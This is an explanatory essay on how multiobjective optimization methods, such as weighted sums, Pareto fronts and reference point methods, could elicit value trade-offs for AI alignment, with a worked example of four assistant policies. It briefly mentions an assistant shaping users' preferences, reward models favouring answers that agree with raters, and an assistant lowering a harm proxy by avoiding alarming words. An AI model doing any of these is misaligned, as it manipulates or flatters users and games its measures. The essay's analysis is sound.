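# Interactive preference elicitation from multiobjective optimization and its use in value alignment

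## Choosing among conflicting values: the basic concepts

Multiobjective optimization is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how to choose an option when several goals conflict. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had to limit deaths, economic damage and psychological harm at the same time. An *objective* is a measured quantity, such as the number of deaths, that someone wants to minimize or maximize because it stands for something they care about. Mathematics can rule out some bad options, but a person has to decide how many jobs are worth how many lives. The literature calls this person the *decision maker*, and *elicitation* means learning the decision maker's preferences by asking questions.

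Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. People want a chat assistant to help them, harm nobody and leave them free to make up their own minds, but it cannot always do all three at once. Developers usually learn what people prefer by showing them two answers and asking which is better. Researchers in multiobjective optimization have spent half a century developing other kinds of questions, and ways to ask them step by step while a computer searches for better options.

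They needed those questions because a computer can search for the best option only when it has a formula to maximize. The obvious formula is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. But someone who cares about several things can rarely say what the weights are. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes this difficulty at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where managers talk about their priorities in ordinary language but the planning software requires exact numbers. Even managers who supply numbers may misjudge their effect, which depends on the scale and units of each objective. In control engineering, *Individual Minima-Informed Multi-Objective Model Predictive Control for Fixed Point Stabilization* (2025) reports that fixed weights have no intuitive meaning and take a lot of manual tuning. In radiotherapy, the planner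 picks weights, waits for the computer to produce a treatment plan, then adjusts the weights and waits again, and can repeat this for many rounds. *Trading robustness* (2025) proposes replacing this routine with a computed range of plans to choose from.

### Four policies for an assistant

Suppose a company has to choose a policy, or general rule of conduct, for how its AI assistant handles requests that carry some risk, such as questions about medication. It has four candidate policies, each scored from 0 to 100 on three objectives: helpfulness, harm avoidance, and user autonomy (how much the assistant leaves decisions to the user). The scores are fictitious, and higher is always better.

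| Policy | Conduct | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | User autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers nearly everything in full | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| B | Answers most questions, with cautions | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| C | Declines any request that carries a risk | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| D | Sets out the options and leaves the choice to the user | 40 | 40 | 90 |

The list of an option's scores is its *objective vector*. Policy A's is (90, 30, 50). In symbols, an option x with k objectives has the vector

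f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₖ(x)).

Option x *dominates* option y when x is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, that is, when fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every i and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for some j. An option is *Pareto optimal*, or nondominated, when no available option dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective vectors of all Pareto optimal options.

All four policies are Pareto optimal. A has the highest helpfulness score, C the highest harm avoidance score and D the highest autonomy score, so no policy dominates any of these three. B doesn't have the highest score on any objective, but A and D score lower than B on harm avoidance and C scores lower on helpfulness, so none of them dominates B. If there were a fifth policy with the scores (50, 50, 45), B would dominate it, and the company could discard it without asking anybody about their values. Dominance can't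 rule out any of the original four, so to choose among them the company needs to know what someone cares about and how much.

Two further points give the range of each objective among the Pareto optimal options. The *ideal point* combines the best value of each objective, here (90, 90, 90). No policy reaches it; if one did, there would be no conflict to resolve. The *nadir point* combines the worst values, here (30, 30, 50). The fifth policy's score of 45 on autonomy does not lower it because that policy is not Pareto optimal.

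With four policies, anyone can read both points off the table. In larger problems, finding the ideal point takes one optimization per objective. The nadir point is much harder to find, and *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) notes that no constructive method exists for calculating it in nonlinear problems. A common rough estimate takes the options that are best on a single objective (A, C and D in the example) and uses the worst score among them on each objective. The estimate happens to be exact here, but it can be wrong when another Pareto optimal option scores even lower on some objective.

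### From several scores to one

A *scalarization* is a formula that turns an objective vector into one number that a computer can optimize. The weighted sum is the best-known example. With equal weights, policies A, C and D tie at 56.7 and B scores 53.3. Weights of 0.34 for helpfulness and 0.33 for each of the others make A the winner. Moving the extra hundredth from helpfulness to autonomy makes D the winner instead. It is hard to imagine a decision maker who could sincerely say in advance which of the two sets of weights was theirs.

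Weighted sums have a second defect, which more careful introspection would not fix. No set of weights makes B the winner, even though B is a good compromise and may be the best of the four options for some people. The average of A and C is (60, 60, 50), which equals B on autonomy and beats it on helpfulness and harm avoidance. Any weighted sum that gives some weight to helpfulness or harm avoidance therefore ranks the average above B, so it must also rank A or C above B. If all the weight goes to autonomy, D wins. A search that relies on weighted sums will therefore never return B. Options that a weighted sum can select are called *supported*, and Ceyhan notes that weighted sums generally recover only these. Other scalarizations, including those that start from target levels stated by the decision maker, can reach the whole front.

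A scalarization is a tool for searching, whereas a *value function*, V(f(x)), models the decision maker by giving higher numbers to preferred objective vectors. Miettinen and colleagues point out that analysts seldom know a person's value function explicitly, though much of the theory assumes that one exists. If V increases whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same, as is usually assumed, the option with the highest value must be Pareto optimal.

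The two ideas come together in a simple inequality that Ceyhan uses. Let F be the set of scalarizations that the software offers, and let x*(s) be the option that it finds when it maximizes scalarization s. Then

max over s in F of V(f(x*(s))) ≤ max over all x of V(f(x)).

The decision maker can get only the options that the available formulas can select. Suppose a decision maker crudely judges each policy by its lowest score alone, so that B is worth 50, D is worth 40, and A and C are worth 30 each. If the software offers only weighted sums, the best this person can get with any weights is D. They lose ten points because of the formula, even if they know exactly what they want.

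### Before, after or during the search

Methods differ in when the decision maker states preferences. In *a priori* methods, the decision maker first states weights, targets or a whole value function, and the computer then finds the option that fits. This takes little computation and suits people who know the problem well, but they have to answer before seeing what is available. Someone who fixed the weights without seeing the table above could not know that only one policy scores more than 50 on autonomy, or that moving to it from A lowers helpfulness by 50 points. Sinha and Wallenius (2022), in *MCDM, EMO and Hybrid Approaches*, a review of the field, also warn that slight deviations in the initial answers may lead to entirely different solutions, just as a shift of one hundredth changed the choice between A and D.

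*A posteriori* methods reverse the order. The computer first finds the whole front, or a good approximation of it, and the decision maker then picks an option from it. Researchers often find the front with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly varies a population of options and selects the better ones. The algorithm starts with a random population and computes each member's objective vector. It then selects the fitter members as parents and makes new options by combining features of two parents (crossover) or altering one at random (mutation). The new options compete with the old for places in the next generation. An option is fitter than any option it dominates, and when neither of two options dominates the other, the algorithm commonly favours the one in the less crowded region. Over many generations, these two rules move the population towards the front and spread it along the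 front. In the example, the policy at (50, 50, 45) might survive for a while but would tend to drop out once the search had found B. With many objectives the search tends to stall, because almost every option is better than every other on at least one objective, and so few options dominate others.

A finished front lets the decision maker choose with all the alternatives in view. This is plainly the right approach with four policies, but it becomes unmanageable as the number of objectives grows. Sinha and Wallenius calculate that covering ten objectives, each divided into ten levels, would take ten billion points, which is too many for anyone to choose from sensibly. One remedy is to prune the front to a small representative set, and *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats pruning as a separate class of method. However, pruning without the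 decision maker's preferences can discard the option they would have liked best.

*Interactive methods* alternate between proposing options and asking for preferences, an approach also called progressive articulation of preferences. The decision maker says what is wrong with a first compromise, the computer finds one or more new options in response, and they repeat this until the decision maker is satisfied or wants to stop. The idea dates from the early 1970s. In some versions, the computer completes a full search between rounds of questions. In others, the decision maker answers while a single search is running, which steers it towards the part of the front that interests them.

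Miettinen and colleagues give two practical reasons for working this way. The computer needs to calculate only the options that matter to the decision maker, and the decision maker needs to compare only a few at a time. They also stress that the decision maker learns from the process. A person who asks for 80 on all three objectives and gets back B learns something about the problem that reflection alone could not have supplied, and may well revise the request.

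If people form their preferences partly as they answer, the options they see, and their order, may influence what they end up wanting. Sinha and Wallenius list anchoring on the first options as one of the field's unsolved problems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI systems, argues more generally that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, and that a system that merely satisfies expressed preferences could do so by shaping what people come to want. The same worry applies to interactive methods, but they at least show people the available trade-offs while they are making up their minds, and let them take back an answer.

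### Value alignment and the single score

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) describe value alignment as the twofold challenge of making AI systems fit human values and keeping the technology under human control. Here the term has a slightly narrower sense: an AI system is aligned to the extent that it acts in keeping with the values of the people it serves or affects, including the balance they would strike where those values conflict. These values are *plural*, meaning that several matter separately, both within one person and across people. Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to build values into a system, and a normative part, which values to build in. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) takes up this distinction. Elicitation can inform both parts, but it cannot settle whose answers ought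 to count.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard technique for bringing people's preferences into a language model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about its answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a model, along with instruction tuning and training on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF is the stage that handles preferences too subtle for such a program.

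The judgements are mostly *pairwise comparisons*, questions that ask which of two options is better. To turn them into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer i has a score rᵢ and that people choose between answers with some randomness:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If one scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point gap raises this to 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101.

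The reward model is fitted by penalizing bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the model scores one answer a point above the other, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons, and the trained model can also score answers no human has judged. The training data contain little information about each preference. Lambert reports that some early projects had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a choice of one answer or the other before training.

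In multiobjective optimization terms, a reward model is an implicit scalarization, since it combines several objectives into one score without anyone writing down how. In the equal-weights tie, a score of 56.7 fits an assistant that answers nearly everything, one that declines anything risky, and one that hands every decision back to the user. A developer who saw only the score could not tell which of the three had earned it, or what would be lost by moving from one to another. The preference labels add little because, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes, a Bradley–Terry model learns from which answer won without learning which qualities decided the choice or how much each counted. Suppose two raters both prefer policy D to policy A, one because of D's high autonomy score and the other because D is slightly better at avoiding harm. If they compare only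 D and A, their labels are identical, even though the first rater may prefer D to C and the second C to D.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly calls the Bradley–Terry model a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Using the model does not imply that human values really are single numbers. But the last step of RLHF trains the language model to produce whatever scores highest, and so uses the approximation as a goal.

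There is some evidence that the compression does damage. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on a widely used collection of comparisons, some on its helpfulness part, some on its harmlessness part and some on both. Of the test items that at least one of the two kinds of specialist judged correctly, the mixed models also got an average of 57 percent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict test, since two specialists with opposite leanings will between them get many items right. Larger models might also do better. The stronger evidence comes from inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons associated with helpfulness and harmlessness were shared between the two, and when the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the specialists into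 a mixed model, the two specialists' activity pushed it in opposite directions.

Scoring objectives separately lets a developer see how much of one is given up for another. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful, and a developer could choose a balance between the two. This improves on a single opaque score. But because the reward is still a weighted sum, a response in policy B's position would never score highest, and somebody still has to decide on the weights. The researchers took their starting weights from rankings by AI models and then changed selected ones by hand.

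A single built-in score has some advantages. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares building preferences into training with training a neutral predictor and applying preferences to its output afterwards. In the paper's economic model, RLHF raises welfare when the objective is stable and the learned reward matches it, but a fixed weighting reduces flexibility when there are several objectives or they are uncertain. Applying preferences afterwards, however, assumes that users can work out the right decision rule and follow it. Gans finds that when this takes too much effort, built-in preferences can serve users better, even though they discard information. Whether people benefit from seeing the trade-offs therefore depends a good deal on how hard the resulting questions are to answer.

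## Turning values into measurable objectives

Before anyone can ask a decision maker to trade helpfulness against safety, somebody has to decide what counts as helpfulness and how to score it. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), an early survey of ways to express preferences in numbers, puts this step at the start of any decision analysis. The decision maker names the objectives and gives each one a scale. The analysts then estimate where each option would lead, quantify the decision maker's preferences and compare the options. Keeney had tried this with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Ordering too little blood led to shortages and ordering too much led to waste, so the two measures were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have and the percentage that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days unused.

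Values for AI systems usually start out vague. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, that guidelines too often describe values in unspecific language, so developers have to interpret them and may do so differently from one context to the next. One old remedy is to arrange objectives in a hierarchy, as Raiffa (1969) did for transport planning and medical treatment in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*. The company in the example might start with "serve users well", split this into helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy, and keep splitting until every branch ends in something it can measure.

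### A measure, a range and a direction

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) lists five properties of a good measure. It should be unambiguous (a score means only one thing), comprehensive (the scale covers every outcome that might occur), direct (the score describes what the decision maker cares about), operational (someone can collect the data) and understandable (people can grasp what a change in the score amounts to).

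These demands conflict, which is why Keeney and Gregory distinguish natural, proxy and constructed measures. For harm avoidance, a natural measure would be the number of users who come to harm after following the assistant's advice. This is direct, but the company will seldom hear about such cases. A proxy would be the share of answers that an automatic filter flags. This is easy to collect, but an assistant could lower it just by avoiding alarming words. A constructed measure is a scale made for the purpose, such as 0 to 100 with a written description of the conduct that earns each score.

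Each objective's range matters too, because it determines what "equally important" means. Equal weights on the raw scores left policies A, C and D tied. Suppose the company rescales each objective so that the worst value among the four policies becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. Helpfulness and harm avoidance run from 30 to 90 but autonomy only from 50 to 90, so a point of autonomy now counts one and a half times as much as a point of helpfulness. With equal weights on the new scores, D wins with 0.44, ahead of A and C at 0.33 and B at 0.28, even though the company's values haven't changed.

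The list of objectives has to be complete, free of double counting and short enough to judge. To test for completeness, an analyst can describe two options with identical scores and ask whether the decision maker would be happy to toss a coin between them. If not, something they care about is missing. It is easy to double count by accident. If the company added "thoroughness" as a fourth objective, and it rose and fell exactly with helpfulness, equal weights on the raw scores would break the tie in favour of A, with 65 against 52.5 for D and 50 for C. People are also more likely to ignore part of a long list.

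### When objectives can be valued separately

Elicitation is much easier if the decision maker can think about two objectives at a time and forget the rest. The condition that allows this is *preferential independence*. A pair of objectives is preferentially independent of the others if the decision maker's preferences between combinations of the two, with the other objectives fixed at some level, do not depend on what that level is. Analysts who use an additive value function,

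V(f(x)) = w₁v₁(f₁(x)) + … + wₖvₖ(fₖ(x)),

where each vᵢ turns the scores on one objective into value and wᵢ is its weight, take this for granted.

An additive formula can easily fail to represent a decision maker's preferences. Suppose one policy scores 70 on helpfulness and 40 on harm avoidance, and another scores 50 and 60. If both score 90 on autonomy, the decision maker may prefer the more helpful policy, because users weigh the risks for themselves. If both score 50 on autonomy, the assistant does more of the deciding, and the same person may prefer the safer policy. No additive formula can represent both preferences. The two policies have the same autonomy score in each case, so the autonomy term cancels when they are compared, and the policy with the higher total at 90 also has the higher total at 50.

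For decisions under uncertainty, Keeney adds a second condition, utility independence, which requires that preferences between gambles on one objective do not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose there are at least three objectives, one of them meets this condition, and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest. Then only two formulas are possible. One is additive, and the other is multiplicative:

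1 + cU = (1 + cw₁u₁) × … × (1 + cwₖuₖ).

Here U is the overall utility, each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and the constant c, which follows from the weights, lets objectives reinforce or substitute for one another. Both formulas need only one curve and one weight per objective. Without these conditions, elicitation takes more questions. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem modelled how 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their more general formula needed eight constants for three objectives.

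Keeney suggests that the simple formulas may still serve as approximations, or that analysts can fit different formulas to different regions. Redefining the objectives is sometimes better. If the decision maker worries about harm mainly when users have not chosen the risk, "harm to users who did not knowingly accept it" may be easier to value separately.

### Searching for norms that serve a value

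Computer scientists who study groups of interacting software agents have taken the step from values to formulas quite literally. They search for *norms*, rules that a designer imposes on the group, which lead it to outcomes that score well on some value. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, represent a value v by a function f_v that gives every state of a simulated society a score from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a set of norms N with the value is the expected score of the final state:

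alignment(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)].

Their example is a society of 200 agents with random starting wealth, ten of whom try to evade tax. In each round the government taxes each fifth of the population at its own rate, catches and fines some of the evaders, adds 5 percent to the proceeds and pays out the total. The norms are five tax rates, five payout shares that must add up to 100 percent, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50 percent) and the size of the fine.

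The score for equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same wealth) to 1 (the most unequal). Fairness here means that evaders should end up poor, and its score is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders in the poorest fifth. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the best norms, estimating each candidate's alignment from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds.

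| What the search maximized | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality alone | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Montes and Sierra also measured each norm's contribution to alignment by averaging the change in alignment when they added the norm to each combination of the others. Tax collection accounted for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality. Payouts, detection and fines mattered about equally for fairness, and tax rates mattered less.

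The searches found four sets of norms, none of which dominates another. Moving from the product norms to the lower-alignment norms, for example, raises equality by 0.03 but lowers fairness by 0.14. A decision maker should judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, but Montes and Sierra settled the question through their choice of formula, without asking anyone.

Multiplying the two scores is also risky. The sign of the product is reversed when both scores are negative, so that two failures do not count as a success, but this does not fix the case where only one score is negative. If fairness is −0.5, raising equality from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the product from −0.1 to −0.4, so the formula ranks the dominated outcome higher. Equality is therefore not preferentially independent of fairness, since whether more equality counts as better or worse depends on the fairness score. Keeney's multiplicative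 formula avoids this problem because its factors never become negative. The flaw did not lead to a bad final choice, since the winning norms score well on both values, but a designer who looked only at those norms would not notice it.

### Several values at once

An alternative is to keep the values as separate objectives and search for the whole Pareto front. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, did this with the same tax scenario by varying the norms. They first optimized for equality and fairness alone, then for five values held by different parts of society. The government wants equality. Among the citizens, grouped into fifths by wealth, the richest fifth wants the largest possible share of total wealth, the next richest wants to gain as much as possible from the payouts, the middle fifth wants fairness, and the poorest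 wants a low tax rate. The researchers gave the second-poorest fifth no value of its own so that they could see how other people's values affect it.

They ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each and compared the resulting fronts by *hypervolume*, the size of the region between a front and a fixed bad point (larger is better). With two values, NSGA-II averaged 0.90, statistically tied with SPEA2 and MOEA/DD at 0.86, while MOMBI2 averaged 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD (0.39) and MOMBI2 (0.38) tied for first, ahead of SPEA2 (0.34) and NSGA-II (0.32). This fits the general difficulty that algorithms relying heavily on dominance, such as NSGA-II and SPEA2, have with many objectives. An algorithm that works well for two values may be a poor choice for five.

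To pick one option from the front, Riad and colleagues had 200 simulated citizens vote. Each citizen picked a norm at random as its priority and voted for the option with the highest numbers for that norm. The votes therefore depended on tax rates, payouts and fines, and not directly on the five values. In the winning five-value option, the poorest fifth pays 71 percent of its wealth in tax each round, the highest rate of any group, although its only goal was a low rate.

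Riad and colleagues report that their two-value option, which scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, improves on the earlier norms of Montes and Sierra, who optimized one value at a time. The comparison is not sound, because the reported norms break the scenario's limits. The payout shares total about 276 percent, and the government catches 92 percent of evaders, although the scenario caps that rate at 50 percent. The program may have rescaled the shares before using them, but that would not explain the catch rate.

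*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to using a person's judgement. It scores the actions that norms regulate instead of simulated outcomes, and takes as input a ranking of values, which could come from a policymaker or a population survey. In the paper's example, agents find rubbish in their path, and the candidate norms permit them to kick it aside, oblige them to clean up whatever blocks their way, or oblige them to clean up all the rubbish they see. For each value, performing an action and skipping it each get a rating from −1 to 1, and an obligation's score is half the difference. For civility, cleaning up what blocks the way is rated 0.8 and skipping it 0, so the obligation scores 0.4, while the same obligation scores −0.5 for timeliness.

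If civility ranks above timeliness, a formula gives them weights of 2 and 1. The obligation to clear one's own path then scores highest, at 0.3, compared with 0 for cleaning up everything and −1 for kicking. But the ranking implies only that civility has the larger weight. If its weight were barely above 1, permission to kick the rubbish aside would win, and if it were anything above 5, the duty to clean up everything would. Asking how much delay a cleaner street is worth could have settled which of the three to choose.

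None of these studies elicits trade-offs from a person. Montes and Sierra use the designer's formula to set them, and Serramia and colleagues derive them from a ranking. Riad and colleagues find a set of options that a person could choose from, but they use random votes instead of a person's choices.

### Are preferences the wrong material?

Some critics think even asking real people would not be enough. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call approaches *preferentist* if they treat preferences as an adequate representation of human values and try to align AI systems with them. They call preference a thin concept because it records that one option is better than another but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and richer concepts such as honesty and health. A system that has learned only the preferences may therefore extend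 them to new cases in ways those people would reject.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 percent never define or describe values and 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for them. But they drew the sample from papers that cite four influential works on training models with human feedback, so some of this reliance on preferences was to be expected.

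Eliciting trade-offs between stated values partly answers the criticism. Suppose an analyst asks the two raters who preferred policy D to policy A for different reasons how much helpfulness they would give up for autonomy. Their answers will differ, and so will the predictions about their preferences between D and C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sympathetic to this kind of model. They propose that people first evaluate options on each value, then weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. They mention multiobjective reinforcement learning as one way to implement this.

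They have two reservations, though. The first is that people sometimes cannot weigh their values against each other. Someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom may have no preference without being indifferent. If a method requires an answer, that answer may mean little, so "I cannot say" should be an allowed reply. They also doubt that values can be reduced to observable features. To judge whether an answer was helpful, one has to work out what the user was trying to do, and a helpfulness score of 55 reflects that judgement without showing how it was made.

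Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that preferences are faulty as well as thin. People say they want accurate and honest AI systems, but when they rate actual answers they tend to reward those that agree with them. Questions about stated values have an advantage here because they ask about people's aspirations, not their reactions to flattering answers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people may act against a value because circumstances constrain them or because they are giving it up for another, so actions are not always a better guide than words.

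But Kazeev and Phan would reject any elicited exchange rate between honesty and approval. They want developers to maximize competence within fixed constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which nobody may trade away. In multiobjective terms, this is a dispute about which values should be objectives and which should be constraints. Asking people about trade-offs cannot settle it, because someone has to decide which values can be traded before asking.

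### What a missing value does

Even perfect elicitation can lead to the wrong recommendation if the list of objectives leaves something out. Suppose the decision maker who judges each policy by its lowest score, and so chooses B, also cares about honesty, which nobody measured. B reduces harm partly by exaggerating dangers, so it would score 20 on honesty, while every other policy would score 70. With honesty included, B is worth only 20 to this person, D is worth 40, and the fifth policy, with scores of (50, 50, 45) on the original objectives, is worth 45. But the company had already discarded the fifth policy, without asking anybody, because B dominated it on those three objectives. Asking more questions about them would not bring it back.

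The danger grows when a computer searches for new options, because it can sacrifice anything unmeasured for a small gain on a measured objective. When Montes and Sierra searched for equality alone, wealth became very even, but in the run they plotted, most of the tax evaders ended up as the society's richest members. Their search for fairness alone pushed evaders down by taxing the upper groups heavily, which also impoverished many law-abiding citizens, whose welfare was not an objective. In the five-value option of Riad and colleagues, the group without a value of its own received by far the smallest payout share, though it also paid the lowest tax rate.

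A badly measured value can mislead in the same way. The equality norms score −0.28 on fairness, better than the −0.59 of a society with no taxes, even though most evaders rise to the top under them. The measure counts only how many evaders are in the poorest fifth, so an evader who is the richest person in society counts the same as one just above the bottom group. It also ignores how small the differences in wealth have become. A decision maker who carefully chose an exchange rate between equality and this measure would still be trading equality against something other than what they mean by fairness.

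Interactive methods offer some protection because the decision maker sees concrete proposals before committing to one. If the company shows some of policy B's answers alongside its scores, someone may notice the exaggeration, which the scores alone don't reveal, then add honesty to the list and run the search again.

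## Asking for target levels

Once the company has scales for helpfulness, harm avoidance and autonomy, the simplest thing it can ask a decision maker is what score they would like on each. Andrzej Wierzbicki turned this question into a method at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Analysts usually worked with weights, which Vilfredo Pareto had introduced into economics in the 1890s. In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki (1979) accepted that weights may describe an anonymous buyer in a market, but doubted that any real person thinks in them. A shopper goes to the supermarket with goals in mind, such as milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for their son, and may add a toy if there is money left over. A senior official asked again and again which alternative they prefer might send the analyst away.

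This is an appeal to everyday experience, not an experiment, but it has some indirect support. Miettinen and colleagues report that the GUESS method, which does little more than ask for targets and return a matching option, did surprisingly well in several comparisons with other interactive methods. They suggest that this may be because the method is simple and flexible, since people seem to prefer methods that let them feel in control.

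### The boss and the staff

*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) describes an ideal organization in which a boss sets a target level for every objective and a staff works out a plan. The boss then accepts the plan or changes the targets. In the software version, the decision maker is the boss and the computer is the staff. The list of target levels is called the *reference point*.

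If the boss's targets are out of reach, the staff should come as close to them as it can. If a plan matches them exactly and no other plan dominates it, the staff should choose that plan. If the staff can beat the targets, it should do so, using its own judgement about how to divide the surplus among the objectives. In every case the plan must be Pareto optimal.

Beating the targets departs from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's account of how people in organizations make decisions. According to Simon, they learn from experience what level to aspire to and stop searching when they find an option that reaches it, even if it isn't the best. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, calls the reference point method "quasi-satisficing" because the decision maker may think in this way, but the computer keeps searching after the targets are met, where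 human staff might stop.

An older method, goal programming, does stop. It picks the option closest to the targets, and no distance can be smaller than zero. Suppose the company had not yet discarded the fifth policy, with scores of (50, 50, 45), and the decision maker asked for exactly those levels. Goal programming would return that policy, although B is better on all three objectives, and the decision maker might never find out that B exists.

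This can happen quite often. In *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, Ogryczak (1994) tried eight pairs of targets on a small problem with two quantities to minimize. Two standard versions of goal programming each returned a dominated option for three of the eight pairs. When the quantities had to be whole numbers, one version did so for four pairs and the other for six, though in some of these cases a Pareto optimal option was equally close and the software simply returned the dominated one. The reference point method never returned a dominated option. Ogryczak also showed that a small change turns goal programming into the reference point method. Goal programming gives every deviation from a target a penalty of zero or more, and the change is to reward doing better than the target.

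### The achievement scalarizing function

To carry out the staff's instructions, the computer needs a formula that depends on the targets. Wierzbicki called it an *achievement scalarizing function*. When every objective is to be maximized, a common version is

s(f(x), r) = minᵢ [(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) / Rᵢ] + ρ Σᵢ [(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) / Rᵢ].

Here fᵢ(x) is the score of option x on objective i, and rᵢ is the target for that objective. Rᵢ is the objective's range, the difference between its ideal and nadir values, which is 60 for helpfulness, 60 for harm avoidance and 40 for autonomy. Each bracket therefore gives the distance above or below the target as a fraction of the range. The first term is the lowest of these fractions, and the second is their sum multiplied by ρ, a small positive number such as 0.01. The computer proposes the option with the highest s.

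Suppose the decision maker asks for 60 on helpfulness, 60 on harm avoidance and 50 on autonomy.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | Autonomy | Lowest | s, with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| B | −0.083 | −0.083 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.085 |
| C | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| D | −0.333 | −0.333 | 1.000 | −0.333 | −0.330 |

As a fraction of the range, the largest shortfall is a half for A and C, a third for D and a twelfth for B, so the computer proposes B. The decision maker also learns from the negative result that no policy meets all three targets.

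Suppose the decision maker decides that B gives the user too little autonomy and changes the targets to (40, 40, 80). A, B and C each fall 30 points short on autonomy, which is three quarters of the range. D matches the first two targets and exceeds the third by ten points, so its lowest fraction is 0 and its value of s is 0.0025. The computer proposes D, and the positive value shows that the targets could all be met and at least one exceeded.

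Without the second term of the formula, the computer could return a dominated option. If developers raised B's harm avoidance from 55 to 58, the new version would dominate the old one. Yet with the original targets, both would have the same lowest fraction, −0.083, because both are five points short on helpfulness. The sum in the second term breaks the tie in favour of the new version. But ρ has to stay small, because above 0.5, D's large surplus on autonomy would outweigh its shortfalls, and D would replace B as the proposal for (60, 60, 50).

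In Wierzbicki's procedure, the analyst first shows the decision maker the best attainable level of each objective. With each proposal, the analyst restates the requested levels, reports the best match that the model allows, and asks whether to accept it or change the targets. The computer can also show neighbouring options by raising one target at a time and searching again. It raises the target by the distance between the original targets and the proposal, so the view of the front is broad when the request was far from it and detailed when the request was close. With the target (60, 60, 50), the distance is about 7 points, and all three extra searches return B again.

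The decision maker does not have to be consistent. Wierzbicki even calls inconsistency valuable, because people who change their targets are learning about the problem. The software should follow simple instructions instead of trying to outguess the user with a model of their preferences, such as a reward model.

### Why targets can reach B and weights cannot

As the first section explained, no weighted sum can select B, because B lies just below the average of A and C. If S is an option's weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that are zero or more, the average beats B by

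½[S(A) + S(C)] − S(B) = 5(w₁ + w₂).

This gap disappears only when all the weight is on autonomy, and then D scores highest. Rescaling the objectives does not help, since it only multiplies each weight by a constant.

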